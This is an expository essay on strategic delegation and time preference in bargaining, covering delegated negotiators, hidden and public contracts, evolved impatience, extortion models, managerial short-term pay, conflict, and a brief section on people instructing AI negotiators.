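In *The Role of Negotiators in Union-Firm Bargaining*, Jones (1989) argued that union members can benefit when their leaders' goals differ from their own, because a negotiator with other goals can hold out for terms that the members could not credibly demand themselves. Earlier observers had explained such differences by union politics or irrationality.

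In *Strategic union delegation and strike activity*, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch apply this to senior workers, who care only about the wage because the firm cannot dismiss them. The union instead wants to maximise its surplus, which is the number of jobs multiplied by how much the wage exceeds what workers could earn elsewhere. The union chooses which kind of delegate to send, the delegate and the firm bargain over the wage by alternating offers, and the firm then decides how many people to employ. Bargaining power depends on relative patience, as it does for Ann and Ben.

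Suppose the workers could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, the firm would hire nobody at $60 an hour, and demand for its product is linear. If the union and the firm are equally patient, delegates who share the union's goal negotiate a wage of $30, while delegates who care only about wages negotiate about $33. The higher wage reduces employment by 11 percent but raises the union's surplus by 19 percent. But if the union has 90 percent of the bargaining power, delegates who care only about wages raise the wage from $38 to almost $53. Employment then falls by two thirds and the surplus by 40 percent. With linear demand, sending such delegates raises the union's surplus only if the union has no more than about 76 percent of the bargaining power.

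A more patient delegate would not have this drawback, because a delegate who differs from the union only in patience still wants the same contract, unlike one who ignores jobs. Suppose both sides discount at 10 percent and the union sends a delegate who discounts at 2 percent and still cares about jobs. The wage rises to about $37 and the surplus by 30 percent, more than with the wage-maximising delegates. Even an extremely patient delegate would not push the wage above $40, which is what the union would choose if it could set the wage alone.

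In the model, strikes can occur when neither side knows the other's discount rate. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch find that the longest strike possible in equilibrium is always longer with wage-maximising delegates. If demand is linear and both rates could be anywhere from 7 to 15 percent, the maximum increases from about 6 periods to 14, where a period is the time over which the rates apply. If the range is 10 to 12 percent, it increases from about 1 period to 2. Most strikes would be shorter than these maximums.

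Uncertainty can even reverse the effect on wages, because it makes many different wages possible with either kind of delegate. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch also apply a result by the economist Joel Watson, who found that a slight chance of being very patient does not help a bargainer, while a slight chance of being impatient can hurt. If that holds for delegates, Ann has to remove any doubt that hers is patient.

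### Groups with one patient member

A group that bargains together may already have a patient member. Even when everyone has to approve a deal, that person's patience does not always make the group hold out longer and benefit the other members. *Time-Preference Heterogeneity and Multiplicity of Equilibria in Two-Group Bargaining* (Cardona and Rubí-Barceló, 2016) shows this in a model where two groups want to move a policy in opposite directions. Each round, a randomly chosen person from either group makes a proposal, which passes only if everyone accepts. One member of one group is more patient than everyone else.

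If strategies cannot depend on past proposals, there is one equilibrium, and the patient member helps their group. If strategies can depend on past proposals and this member is patient enough, there are other equilibria. In the worst of these, the group's impatient members make the same proposals as their opponents, which concede more than is needed to satisfy the other side.

They do this because their patient colleague would reject a better proposal. In this equilibrium, if an impatient member asks for more, everyone expects the group to do better in the next round. The patient member would rather wait for that, so they reject the proposal even though it would have benefited the whole group. The impatient member doesn't want to wait, so they propose something worse. Nobody expects an improvement after that, so everyone accepts. Cardona and Rubí-Barceló see no special reason to expect this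 equilibrium over the others, but it shows that a patient member can make the rest of the group worse off. They also note that patience can be a disadvantage under majority rule, because a proposer who needs only some of the votes can leave out people who would hold out for more.

The group could avoid the problem by letting the patient member negotiate alone. Then nobody else can make a weak proposal, and the bargaining is again between two delegates. An experiment in *Bargaining with Two-Person-Groups* (2012) suggests that merely having a patient person in the group may achieve little. Two pairs of people bargained with each other, and the members of each pair differed in patience. In theory, only the more patient member of each pair should affect the outcome, since the less patient one would agree to anything, but in the experiment the patient member's influence was sometimes quite small.

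## What if the other side cannot see the negotiator's preferences, or they can be changed back?

In the opening example, the buyer offered 54 instead of 15 because they could see that the seller's delegate was patient. If the buyer knows there is a delegate but cannot find out how patient the delegate is, the offer will be the same whoever the seller appoints.

This changes whom she wants to appoint. If she expects an offer of 54, a patient delegate has no advantage, because an impatient one would accept it too. If a lower offer is possible, a patient delegate is worse, because they might reject an offer she would want to accept. She therefore does best to appoint someone who discounts as heavily as she does. The buyer can work this out and offers 15.

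Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a hidden contract between a principal and an agent does not change which outcomes of a game can be Nash equilibria under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting them to work hard, and the principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms that the principal included for other reasons can commit the agent, and this may hurt the principal. A firm might pay commission only to make its sales agents work, but commission also gives them a reason to accept a low price rather than lose the sale. A buyer who knows that such agents usually earn commission could exploit this without seeing the contract.

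Even a little doubt about what the other side sees can matter. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that the advantage of moving first can disappear if the second mover observes the first move with any error at all. If the buyer is certain that the seller has chosen a patient delegate, any sign of impatience will look like a false reading. The seller can then safely choose an impatient one, so the buyer was wrong to be certain. (Bagwell's result applies to equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

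### What the buyer can infer from the hiring itself

Katz's result covers all Nash equilibria, including those that depend on threats nobody would carry out. When the seller bargains in person, there is a Nash equilibrium in which she plans to refuse anything below 54 and the buyer offers 54. Backward induction rules it out, because she would accept less if the buyer offered it. A patient delegate would refuse the lower offer, even if the buyer cannot see the delegate's preferences. A delegate with hidden preferences therefore adds no new Nash equilibrium outcome, but can make an existing one credible.

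*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a small ultimatum game. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she plays for herself, she would accept the low offer, so he makes it.

Now suppose she can hire a delegate at a total cost of less than $4. The delegate has one of two contracts. Under the tough one, the delegate gets paid for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. Under the weak one, the delegate gets paid for accepting either offer. The proposer can see that he faces a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has.

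A high offer brings him $1 under either contract. A low offer brings him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so he will make the low offer if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is more than 20 percent. This leads to two kinds of equilibrium. In one, she doesn't hire anyone, because he would assume that any delegate was probably weak. In the other, she hires a delegate who is at least 80 percent likely to be tough, and he makes the high offer.

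Koçkesen and Ok think the second kind is more reasonable. A weak delegate would accept whatever the principal would have accepted herself, so the principal would be paying for nothing. If she has hired someone, the proposer should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means inferring what a player intends to do from what the player has already given up. Using a formal version of this idea, Koçkesen and Ok prove that the result holds in a large class of games where players move in turn and see each other's moves. The principal always delegates if the cost is low enough and if she prefers to the usual outcome some Nash equilibrium in which the other side's plans are credible.

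The same reasoning could help the seller. If a delegate costs her 5, an impatient one would leave her with 10 instead of the 15 she could get alone, so the buyer should expect a patient one. But this works only if the buyer can't think of another reason she hired a delegate. People use estate agents and lawyers because they are busy or need expertise, so a buyer who meets one learns little about the client's strategy. The buyer also learns little if the delegate costs almost nothing. Koçkesen and Ok also mention that an experiment on forward induction in a different game gave it mixed support.

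### Public contracts allow many outcomes

When both sides can see each other's contracts, delegation can support a wide range of outcomes. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games that principals play through delegates whose contracts are public. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a later paper on commitment devices, describes the result as a partial folk theorem. A folk theorem shows that many outcomes can be equilibria, usually because the players expect to meet again. Here the players meet only once, and the contracts replace the threat of future retaliation.

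Ann and Ben could use such contracts to escape their prisoner's dilemma, in which each paid 5 cents for a delegate and kept 45 cents instead of 50. Suppose Ann publicly arranges for a delegate to step in, and charge her, only if Ben sends one. Ben then gains nothing by sending a delegate first, because Ann's would join the talks and he would end up with 45 cents. If he makes the same arrangement, both can bargain in person and get 50.

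However, if each delegate steps in only when the other does, the two contracts allow either both or neither to step in, so they need to specify which. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* discusses a similar idea about the prisoner's dilemma, the "widespread intuition" that two players could cooperate if each could see the other's strategy and make cooperation depend on it. Public contracts can also leave Ann and Ben where they started, because if both hire delegates unconditionally, neither can do better by changing their own contract alone.

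### Calling off the delegate

So far, the seller could not interfere after appointing her delegate. Suppose the buyer can see that the delegate is patient but offers 20 anyway. The delegate wants to refuse, but the seller would rather dismiss the delegate and take the 20. If she can do this freely, the buyer has no reason to offer more than 15.

*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sakovics, 2001) examines this problem. With the seller's numbers, if overruling her delegate costs her 10, she will do it for any offer above 25. The buyer therefore offers slightly more than 25, and after paying the 10 she is left with 15, the same as without a delegate. The buyer has to offer 54 only if overruling costs her at least 39, the whole amount she hoped to gain, and any smaller cost raises the price without making her better off.

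The 39 is the 60 she would be waiting for times 0.65, the difference between the two discount factors. When offers come quickly, the discount factors per round are much closer, so a small obstacle is enough. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $1 million, each has a discount rate of 10 percent, and offers are a week apart. Ann's delegate, whose discount rate is 2 percent, can win about $830,000. When Ben makes an offer, the lowest amount Ann would accept is only about $1,300 below the lowest her delegate would accept, because refusing delays the deal by just a week. Ann will therefore never overrule the delegate if doing so costs her more than $1,300.

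But if overruling is free, Ben can offer $1,300 less. Both sides will also expect him to get a similar concession in every later round, so Ann has less to gain by refusing now. These small concessions compound until her share is back to half.

Persuading a delegate can be much cheaper than replacing one. Suppose the seller's delegate earns 2 percent of the price. The delegate values 2 percent of 60 in a year at 1.08 today, and 2 percent of 20 now at 0.40. The seller can therefore pay the delegate an extra 0.68 to accept 20, and she gains almost 5 from the sale by her own discounting. If the buyer expects such side payments, an offer of about 16 will be enough. Paying the delegate a small percentage keeps the fee down, but it also gives the delegate little to lose by giving in.

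Changing one's own δ has an advantage over appointing a delegate, because nobody can overrule a seller who has changed her own preference. When she is offered 20, she values waiting at 54 and doesn't want to become impatient again just to accept the offer. The change is useless only if it will end on its own before she has to answer, or if she has arranged for something to reverse it. The drawback is that her new preference also applies to everything else she does.

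Principals who use several delegates may find it easier to keep a commitment. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, found that when firms delegate decisions to other firms, the delegation can be credible even if contracts are hidden or open to renegotiation. In their model, this requires at least two agent firms with separate owners. Each agent knows that the principal might later renegotiate with the others, which limits the contracts it will accept. Ann has only one delegate, so this limit is absent in her case.

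Sometimes a principal can take back the negotiations at any time. In *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021), a president decides in each period whether to send a diplomat or negotiate in person with a foreign country, which makes all the offers. Unlike the president, the diplomat knows what an agreement would cost. The diplomat also benefits only from deals that he or she brokers. Everyone discounts at the same rate, so the president and the diplomat disagree only about which deals are worth making.

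The president will take over once the diplomat has refused enough offers. The foreign country expects this, so it never offers as much as it would if the diplomat were certain to stay. The president can still gain by delegating, but less than if she could commit to it permanently. She gains only from agreements reached at the very start, so Kosterina concludes that if negotiations drag on, the president is getting no benefit from having the diplomat. The possibility of bypassing the diplomat is one cause of delay, since the foreign country may prefer to wait for a chance to deal with the president.

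### Preferences that evolve

Economists have also asked which preferences would survive if nobody chose them. In their models, people act on their preferences, and the preferences that spread are those whose holders do best by some objective measure, such as money or number of offspring. Evolution takes the place of the principal, who chooses the agent's preferences in strategic delegation. *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) compares the two approaches as explanations of economic institutions.

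Imagine a large population of sellers like the one in the example. Each seller's success depends on her earnings, discounted at the original δ of 0.25, but some sellers act as if their δ were 0.9. If buyers can tell them apart, the patient sellers get 54 and the others get 15, so patience spreads.

If buyers can't tell patient sellers from impatient ones, they have to make everyone the same offer. An offer of 15 earns a buyer 65 from an impatient seller and nothing from a patient one. An offer of 54 earns 26 from either. Buyers therefore offer 54 only if more than 60 percent of sellers are patient, and the impatient sellers then get 54 as well. If a few buyers make lower offers by mistake, the impatient sellers accept some that the patient ones refuse, and do slightly better. The share of patient sellers therefore shrinks until it falls below 60 percent. Buyers then switch to offering 15,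 and even the sellers who refuse and wait a year get only the equivalent of 15.

General results follow the same pattern. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, a player benefits from some distortion of their preferences when opponents can see it, so evolution does not eliminate such distortions. This can hold even when opponents see the preferences imperfectly. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) find that when preferences are hidden, evolution tends to favour people who pursue their own material payoff. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that with hidden preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the objective payoffs. Katz found something similar for hidden contracts.

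These models take the visibility of preferences as given. But Heller and Mohlin's work on deception suggests that evolution can also produce mimics, so preferences that are visible at first may not stay visible.

### Experiments with human delegates

Experiments suggest that people respond to delegates in ways the theory does not predict. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play an ultimatum game, and in some versions one side played through a delegate.

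Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a final offer. Adding a third player may make the game feel more competitive, so responders accept less. Responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate and the proposer couldn't see the arrangement. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer. By forward induction, they should have expected a tougher delegate, at least where hiring one was costly and voluntary. For a seller with a hidden delegate, this is worse than Katz's result, in which the delegate makes no difference.

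Proposers do not always benefit from using agents. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), agents competed to make proposals on behalf of principals. Offers to responders were significantly higher when principals had to use agents than when they made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier findings to the responders' power to reject offers and to how principals paid their agents.

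People also lie about delegating when nobody can check. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), the proposer in an ultimatum game could let a third party make the offer and could send the responder a message about who had made it. A significant number of proposers made the offer themselves but claimed to have delegated it. If false claims are this common, an honest seller may need to let the buyer verify her delegate's authority.

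Delegates also don't always treat their instructions as the principal intends. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* reports experiments in which proposers set an upper or lower limit on what an intermediary could offer. Apart from ruling out some offers, these limits had much the same effect as a suggestion that the intermediary was free to ignore. A seller may therefore do better to appoint someone who is already patient than to tell an impatient person to hold out.

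Visible incentives can also fail if opponents don't respond to them. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested a standard theory about two competing firms that choose how much to produce. Each owner could pay a manager based on profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, because it makes their manager produce more and leads the rival to produce less. Participants rarely chose it, and they were right not to, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory predicted. Similarly, a patient delegate would not help the seller if the buyer didn't adjust the offer.

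### People who instruct AI negotiators

Preferences are easy to write into an AI negotiator's instructions, but the other side usually cannot read those instructions. Liang and Xu avoided this problem in their supply-chain experiment by telling both models both discount factors. Real firms would need a way to show each other their prompts and prove that these were the prompts in use.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) set up an experimental market where people wrote instructions for AI buyers and sellers, which then negotiated for them. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. The researchers matched the same agents with different opponents and found that results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The writer often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared.

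They also found large differences in what they call "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective. The opponent doesn't know the agent's preferences, and the person who instructed it may be mistaken about them too. Someone who asks for a patient negotiator and gets an impatient one has the same problem as a principal who misjudges a human delegate, and may not find out until the deal is done.

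*Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which people traded chips and could let an AI delegate act for them. They could read the delegate's reasons but could not veto or change its decision. Other players could not tell whether an offer came from a person or an AI, so they could not respond to the delegation itself, and any benefit had to come from the AI making better trades.

A trial with real goods also provides little evidence that tougher instructions help a negotiator. In December 2025, Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which its model Claude traded personal belongings on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, some employees asked their agents to be polite and others told them to negotiate aggressively. Aggressive instructions had no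 statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much sellers earned or how much buyers paid. The market was small, and it tested patience only indirectly, because an agent can bargain aggressively without being prepared to wait.

There is some evidence that people stick with their delegates even when they could interfere. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, discusses experiments in which people programmed an agent in advance to play for them. In one, group members had to reach a shared target and could revise their programs along the way. They kept aiming for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people who played in person. The review describes delegation as a form of commitment that limits emotional reactions to what others do. If bargainers behave the same way, a delegate could have some effect even when the principal is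 free to intervene. But a buyer who knows this could still test the seller with an offer of 20, which she would have good reason to accept even if she felt calm about it.

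## When does it pay to become less patient?

In the cases so far, refusing a deal meant waiting longer for something good, so patience made refusing easier. But when a demand comes with a threat of later harm, refusing is easier for someone who cares less about the future.

Suppose an extorter tells a shopkeeper to pay 60 now or lose stock worth 100 in a year, and she believes him. If her yearly δ is 0.9, the loss is equivalent to 90 today, so she pays. If her δ is 0.5, it is equivalent to only 50, so she refuses. An extorter who knows this could lower his demand to 50. But if making the threat credible costs him 55, he can't profit from threatening her, so he leaves her alone.

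A shopkeeper with a δ of 0.9 could therefore save 60 by visibly lowering it to 0.5. Like the patient seller, she gains only through how someone else responds. If the extorter doesn't notice the change and threatens her, she keeps her 60 but loses something she originally valued at 90. If threats cost him only 20, he will still make one, and she will pay 50 instead of 60. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a more extreme case, in which a man facing an armed robber makes himself irrational so that threats no longer influence him.

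Her protection also depends on how long the harm takes to arrive. If the extorter could destroy the stock in a month, the loss would be equivalent to losing 94 today, even with a yearly δ of 0.5, and she would pay. If the payment and the harm fell on the same future day, she would discount them equally, so her δ would make no difference.

### Farmers and sheriffs

Research on how time preferences evolve has mostly considered people who make decisions alone, and has often found that selection favours patience. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, show that threats can change this. In their game, a population consists of farmers and sheriffs who meet at random. Everyone starts a round with one bushel of wheat. A farmer who doesn't meet a sheriff plants some of his wheat, eats the rest, and eats the harvest a period later. If he does meet one, the round has three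 periods:

1. The sheriff sees the farmer's discount factor, δ₁. She invests an amount k₂ of her wheat in the means to punish him, and demands a payment d. He then plants k₁ and decides whether to pay.
2. The farmer harvests Ak₁^α + g and makes any payment he agreed to. The g is what the meeting adds to his output, for example because the sheriff protects his land.
3. If he paid less than d, the sheriff inflicts a loss of ABk₂^α on him.

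A, B and α are constants. B is greater than 1, because wheat is easier to destroy than to grow, and α is between 0 and 1, so each extra bushel invested adds less than the one before. By the third period, the sheriff has already spent the resources needed for the punishment, so carrying it out uses no more.

If the farmer pays, his payoff is

1 − k₁ + δ₁(Ak₁^α + g − d)

If he doesn't, it is

1 − k₁ + δ₁(Ak₁^α + g) − δ₁²ABk₂^α

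The farmer discounts the payment once and the punishment twice, so he will pay any demand up to δ₁ABk₂^α. The sheriff sets her demand, d, at that maximum and chooses k₂ to maximize her payoff, 1 − k₂ + δ₂d, where δ₂ is her discount factor. An impatient farmer is a poor target because she can collect less from him for any given threat, which makes it less worthwhile for her to invest in threatening him.

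For example, suppose A is 1, B is 1.2, α is one half and the sheriff's δ is 1. If the farmer's δ is also 1, the sheriff invests 0.36 bushels, threatens him with a loss of 0.72 and demands 0.72. If his δ is 0.5, she invests 0.09, threatens a loss of 0.36 and demands only 0.18.

Levine and colleagues measure evolutionary success by total wheat, without discounting. By this measure, an impatient farmer gains less from each crop because he plants too little. With a δ of 0.5, he gains about 0.19 bushels from planting, compared with 0.25 for a farmer with a δ of 1. But he saves 0.54 bushels whenever he meets a sheriff, so he does better overall if more than about 12 percent of the population are sheriffs.

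Sheriffs, by contrast, always do better if they are patient. A sheriff invests now for a payment that arrives a period later, so an impatient one invests too little. She has no strategic reason to be impatient, because the farmer responds to the punishment he faces, whatever her preferences are. Selection therefore pushes sheriffs towards a δ of 1 while keeping farmers below it.

If farmers can have any δ and g is half a bushel, the population in this example settles at about 6 percent sheriffs, and farmers have a δ of about 0.85. Levine and colleagues find that farmers become less patient as punishment becomes more destructive, and more patient as g increases.

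It would be efficient for people who produce things to be patient and for people who live by making threats to be impatient, but selection leads to the reverse. Farmers would grow the most if they were perfectly patient. Whatever sheriffs invest in punishment is wasted, and they would invest nothing if they cared only about the present. In the example, total wheat would be highest if a quarter of the population were sheriffs, all with a δ of 0, because a meeting between a farmer and a sheriff adds half a bushel even when she demands nothing. The equilibrium has far fewer sheriffs, because the farmer gets the extra output and the sheriff gets only what she can take by threats.

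This works only if sheriffs can tell which farmers are impatient, just as patience spread among sellers only if buyers could recognise it. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that sheriffs could see how much a farmer planted during his life, work out his δ from this, and expect his children to have inherited it. The farmer's impatience then brings him no benefit, but it helps his children because sheriffs demand less from them.

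In that version, nobody sees how a farmer played until his life is over, so he has no reason to pretend. If sheriffs could watch him throughout his life, a patient farmer might act impatiently to discourage later demands. As Levine and colleagues point out, this pretense takes patience, because building a reputation means giving something up now for a benefit later.

### Pay that rewards short-term results

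Companies can gain a different kind of advantage by rewarding their managers for short-term results. Xiong (2018), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Market Competition*, models two firms deciding whether to take on the same project, such as entering a new market. Each firm's fixed cost is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and only that firm's manager knows it when she decides. Suppose a firm that enters alone earns 0.8 before this cost. If both enter, price competition reduces their revenue to zero and each loses its fixed cost. Each manager's pay can depend on the share price just after her decision, on the firm's eventual profit, or on both.

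If there is only one firm, shareholders who care about eventual profit do best to tie the manager's pay entirely to that profit. She then invests whenever the project costs less than 0.8, and the firm's expected profit is 0.32. Suppose shareholders instead tie 35 percent of her pay to the short-term share price. Investors can see that she has started the project but not what it will cost, so they value it at the average profit of the projects she would start. A project costing 0.9 will lose the firm 0.1, but starting it raises the share price by about 0.3, so she goes ahead. She would do the same at any cost up to 0.97, which lowers the firm's expected profit to about 0.31.

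The same eagerness becomes useful when the firm has a rival, because a rival manager who expects the firm to enter the market is less likely to enter herself. The table shows Xiong's figures for the expected profits of two firms, A and B, when each chooses between paying its manager only for eventual profit and tying 35 percent of the manager's pay to the short-term price.

| | B pays for the long term | B pays for the short term |
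|---|---|---|
| A pays for the long term | A 0.099, B 0.099 | A 0.006, B 0.243 |
| A pays for the short term | A 0.243, B 0.006 | A 0.079, B 0.079 |

If both firms pay for the long term, each manager enters when her cost is below 0.444. If only A switches to short-term pay, its manager enters at any cost below 0.865, and B's manager enters only below 0.108. Each firm does better with short-term pay whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn less than if neither had. This is the same dilemma that led Ann and Ben to hire delegates. The outcome is worse if the firms can put any weight they like on the short-term price. Xiong shows that with a project this valuable, both tie pay entirely to that price and expect no profit.

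Customers benefit because both firms are more likely to enter and then compete on price. In Xiong's model, customers gain more than the firms lose, though Xiong warns that this result depends on special features of the model.

The rival must be able to see the manager's contract. Xiong and Jiang (2022), in *Economic consequences of managerial compensation contract disclosure*, find that firms pay only for long-term results when they keep these contracts private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed firms to publish details of executive pay since 2006. HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where Xiong works, explains in a summary of the research that the rule was meant to help investors oversee firms but also lets competitors see managers' incentives.

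But the project's cost must stay hidden from investors. If they knew it, the share price would fall when a manager started a project that was bound to lose money, and short-term pay would no longer make her aggressive. Xiong finds that firms would therefore choose not to reveal their costs, even if they could do so credibly.

Some evidence links competition with short-term pay. Xiong studied 1,845 US companies between 1998 and 2017, with 17,843 yearly observations. On average, executives had to wait 1.24 years before their pay was fully theirs. The wait was shorter at companies whose products were more like their competitors', by about three weeks, or 5 percent of the average, for each standard deviation of similarity. Xiong also used total industry sales as a measure of competition. Xiong writes that a comparable increase in sales shortens the wait by 0.48 years, but the paper's regression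 results imply only about 0.06 years, again around three weeks.

These correlations are small and could have other causes. Industries with many similar products may also change quickly, which would make it harder to judge managers by long-term results. A stronger test would compare how pay changed after the 2006 rule at firms with and without close rivals.

Short-term pay makes a manager act as if she cared less about the future, but it doesn't change her time preference. In Xiong's model, the project's costs and revenue count at the same time, so a manager paid only for eventual profit would choose the same projects whatever her δ. Short-term pay makes her aggressive because investors can't tell a good project from a bad one. If a project requires spending now for revenue later, a truly impatient owner would be less willing to start it and less of a threat to competitors. A contract that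 the firm can rewrite may also deter a rival less, like a delegate whom the seller can dismiss.

### What impatience costs

The shopkeeper who lowers her δ to 0.5 to deter extorters will do worse when she bargains. If she and a supplier with a δ of 0.9 make each other rapid offers over how to split a gain of 100, she will get about 13 by the alternating-offers result, instead of the 50 she would have got with her original δ. Two such negotiations would cost her 74, more than the 60 she saved from the extorter. Like the farmer, she may also invest too little in her own business.

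The shopkeeper could avoid most of this by letting an impatient delegate respond to extorters while she negotiated with suppliers herself. A manager about to retire might do just as well, because someone who will be gone before the stock is destroyed has little reason to pay, however patient they are. But such a manager might ignore threats that the shopkeeper would want to take seriously, such as a warning from a fire inspector.

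Impatience also makes a person harder to trust, because many agreements last only as long as the parties place enough value on what they would lose by cheating. Suppose two oil producers share a cartel profit of 100 a year. Either can cheat and take the whole 100 this year, after which the cartel collapses and both earn nothing. A producer with discount factor δ who gets a share s every year values this stream at s/(1 − δ), and so will cooperate only if s is at least 100 × (1 − δ). The producer therefore needs 10 a year if δ is 0.9, but 40 a year if δ is 0.6.

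Impatience can be a source of strength. Levine and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Blaydes of how the oil cartel OPEC divides its profits, in which the more impatient members need larger payments to keep to the agreement. But a higher minimum helps a member only if it would otherwise have received less. If the two producers would have shared the profit equally anyway, lowering one's δ from 0.9 to 0.6 gains it nothing. And if both had a δ of 0.4, each would need 60, and there could be no cartel. The producers would then lose the whole profit, though outsiders might prefer that.

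*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) reports an experiment in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with a fixed probability. People took advantage of each other significantly less when further rounds were more likely. The experiment didn't vary anyone's time preference, but the probability of continuing has the same role in the theory as a discount factor, so someone known to be impatient should expect fewer offers of cooperation.

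But people who care about the future are also easier to coerce. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) reviews results showing that almost any outcome can occur in equilibrium when players care enough about the future, including outcomes worse for a player than any equilibrium of a single meeting. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who must repeatedly decide whether to give an opponent an expensive gift, while the opponent decides whether to drown them in burning oil. The threat of oil in later rounds can make a patient player keep giving, but it has no effect on a sufficiently impatient one. Whether becoming less patient helps someone therefore depends partly on whether their relationships rest mainly on rewards or on threats.

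### Does a longer horizon make conflict worse?

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) argue in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* that caring about the future can make conflict worse even when neither side is simply extorting the other. In their model, agents compete over resources across time, and they waste more when they value the future more. Waste also increases with their initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is.

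That model didn't allow the two sides to settle. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, added this option and found that patience could still lead to war. Their argument requires that the sides can't make a binding agreement to disarm, and that a war changes their relative strength for longer than a settlement does. If they settle, they have to keep paying for weapons every year, while the winner of a decisive war can stop. The more the sides care about later years, the more attractive it is to fight now.

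Suppose two equally strong sides compete for a prize of 100 in each period, and each spends 30 per period on arms. A war destroys 30 of the prize once, but afterwards the winner keeps the prize and nobody needs weapons. If they stay at peace, the two sides together spend 60 on arms in every later period. With a discount factor of p per period, that spending is worth 60p/(1 − p) today. When p is above one third, this is more than the 30 a war would destroy, so at least one side prefers war however they divide the prize.

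McBride and Skaperdas tested this with 72 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, using the same numbers. Pairs of players could split the prize or fight for it, with the computer choosing the winner at random. The probability of another round was 0, 50 or 75 percent. Participants chose to fight significantly more often when another round was possible, and 54 percent of them chose it more often at both 50 and 75 percent than at 0. A higher chance of another round had encouraged cooperation in Dal Bó's experiment, which used the same probabilities, but it encouraged conflict in this game because the winner of a single fight could never face retaliation.

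This doesn't mean that the players would have gained by becoming less patient. With a 75 percent chance of another round, splitting the prize brought each player 80 on average, while fighting brought 155. If impatience had led both to settle, each would have gone on paying for weapons and ended up worse off, as judged by their original preferences. If only one had become impatient and could negotiate the terms, that player would have accepted a smaller settlement.

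The two sides have more to gain from becoming less patient when they also choose how much to spend on arms. In McBride and Skaperdas's equations, if a war destroys half the prize for one period, raising both sides' discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their spending. If both became less patient, they would spend less on weapons and have the same chance of winning, so a war would cost both less. But if they start out equally strong and equally patient, neither gains by changing its time preference alone.

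Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that patience can both help and hinder agreements between states. In Fearon's model, two states must first agree on one of two deals and then keep to it. Both want an agreement, but each prefers a different deal and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. Patience makes a deal easier to enforce, because patient states place more value on the future cooperation they would lose by cheating. But it also makes holding out more attractive, because they place more value on the future benefits of getting the deal they prefer.

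If D is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement, the average delay is

D / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D))

Here the benefits of a deal total 1 a year across the two states. If D is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal, the average time to agreement is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent, two years at 5 percent, and ten years at 1 percent. These figures are for equilibria in which neither side gives in at the start, and Fearon notes that others have shorter delays.

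A longer delay is not necessarily worse for the states, because they also mind waiting less. In this example, they lose about 9 percent of the value of an agreement at all three discount rates, measured by their own discounting. Fearon also gives both states the same discount rate, so we can't infer from this result whether one state would benefit if it alone became less patient.

The delay also depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, they should agree immediately, as Ann and Ben did. Fearon reports that if they don't know each other's costs, greater patience can speed up or slow down agreement, depending on the rules of the negotiation and which equilibrium they reach.

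## Why appoint a central banker whose priorities differ from society's?

In the earlier cases, a buyer, an extorter or a rival firm responded to someone's preferences. When a country appoints a central banker, workers and firms respond to the banker's preferences. They set wages and prices based on the inflation they expect, which depends on what they think the banker wants. A country may therefore do better, by its own standards, with a banker who cares more about inflation than the country does, or who is more patient.

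### How good intentions lead to inflation

Suppose workers and firms agree on wages in January for the whole year. If inflation then turns out higher than they expected, wages are worth less, so firms hire more people and output rises. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, and y the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Output also depends on a shock, ε, such as a jump in the price of oil, which averages zero:

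y = π − πᵉ + ε

Society dislikes inflation, but it would also like output to be k percent above normal. Its loss for the year is

a(y − k)² + π²

where a is the weight it puts on output. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain why society might want more output than it normally gets. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage people from working, so they produce less than would be best for everyone.

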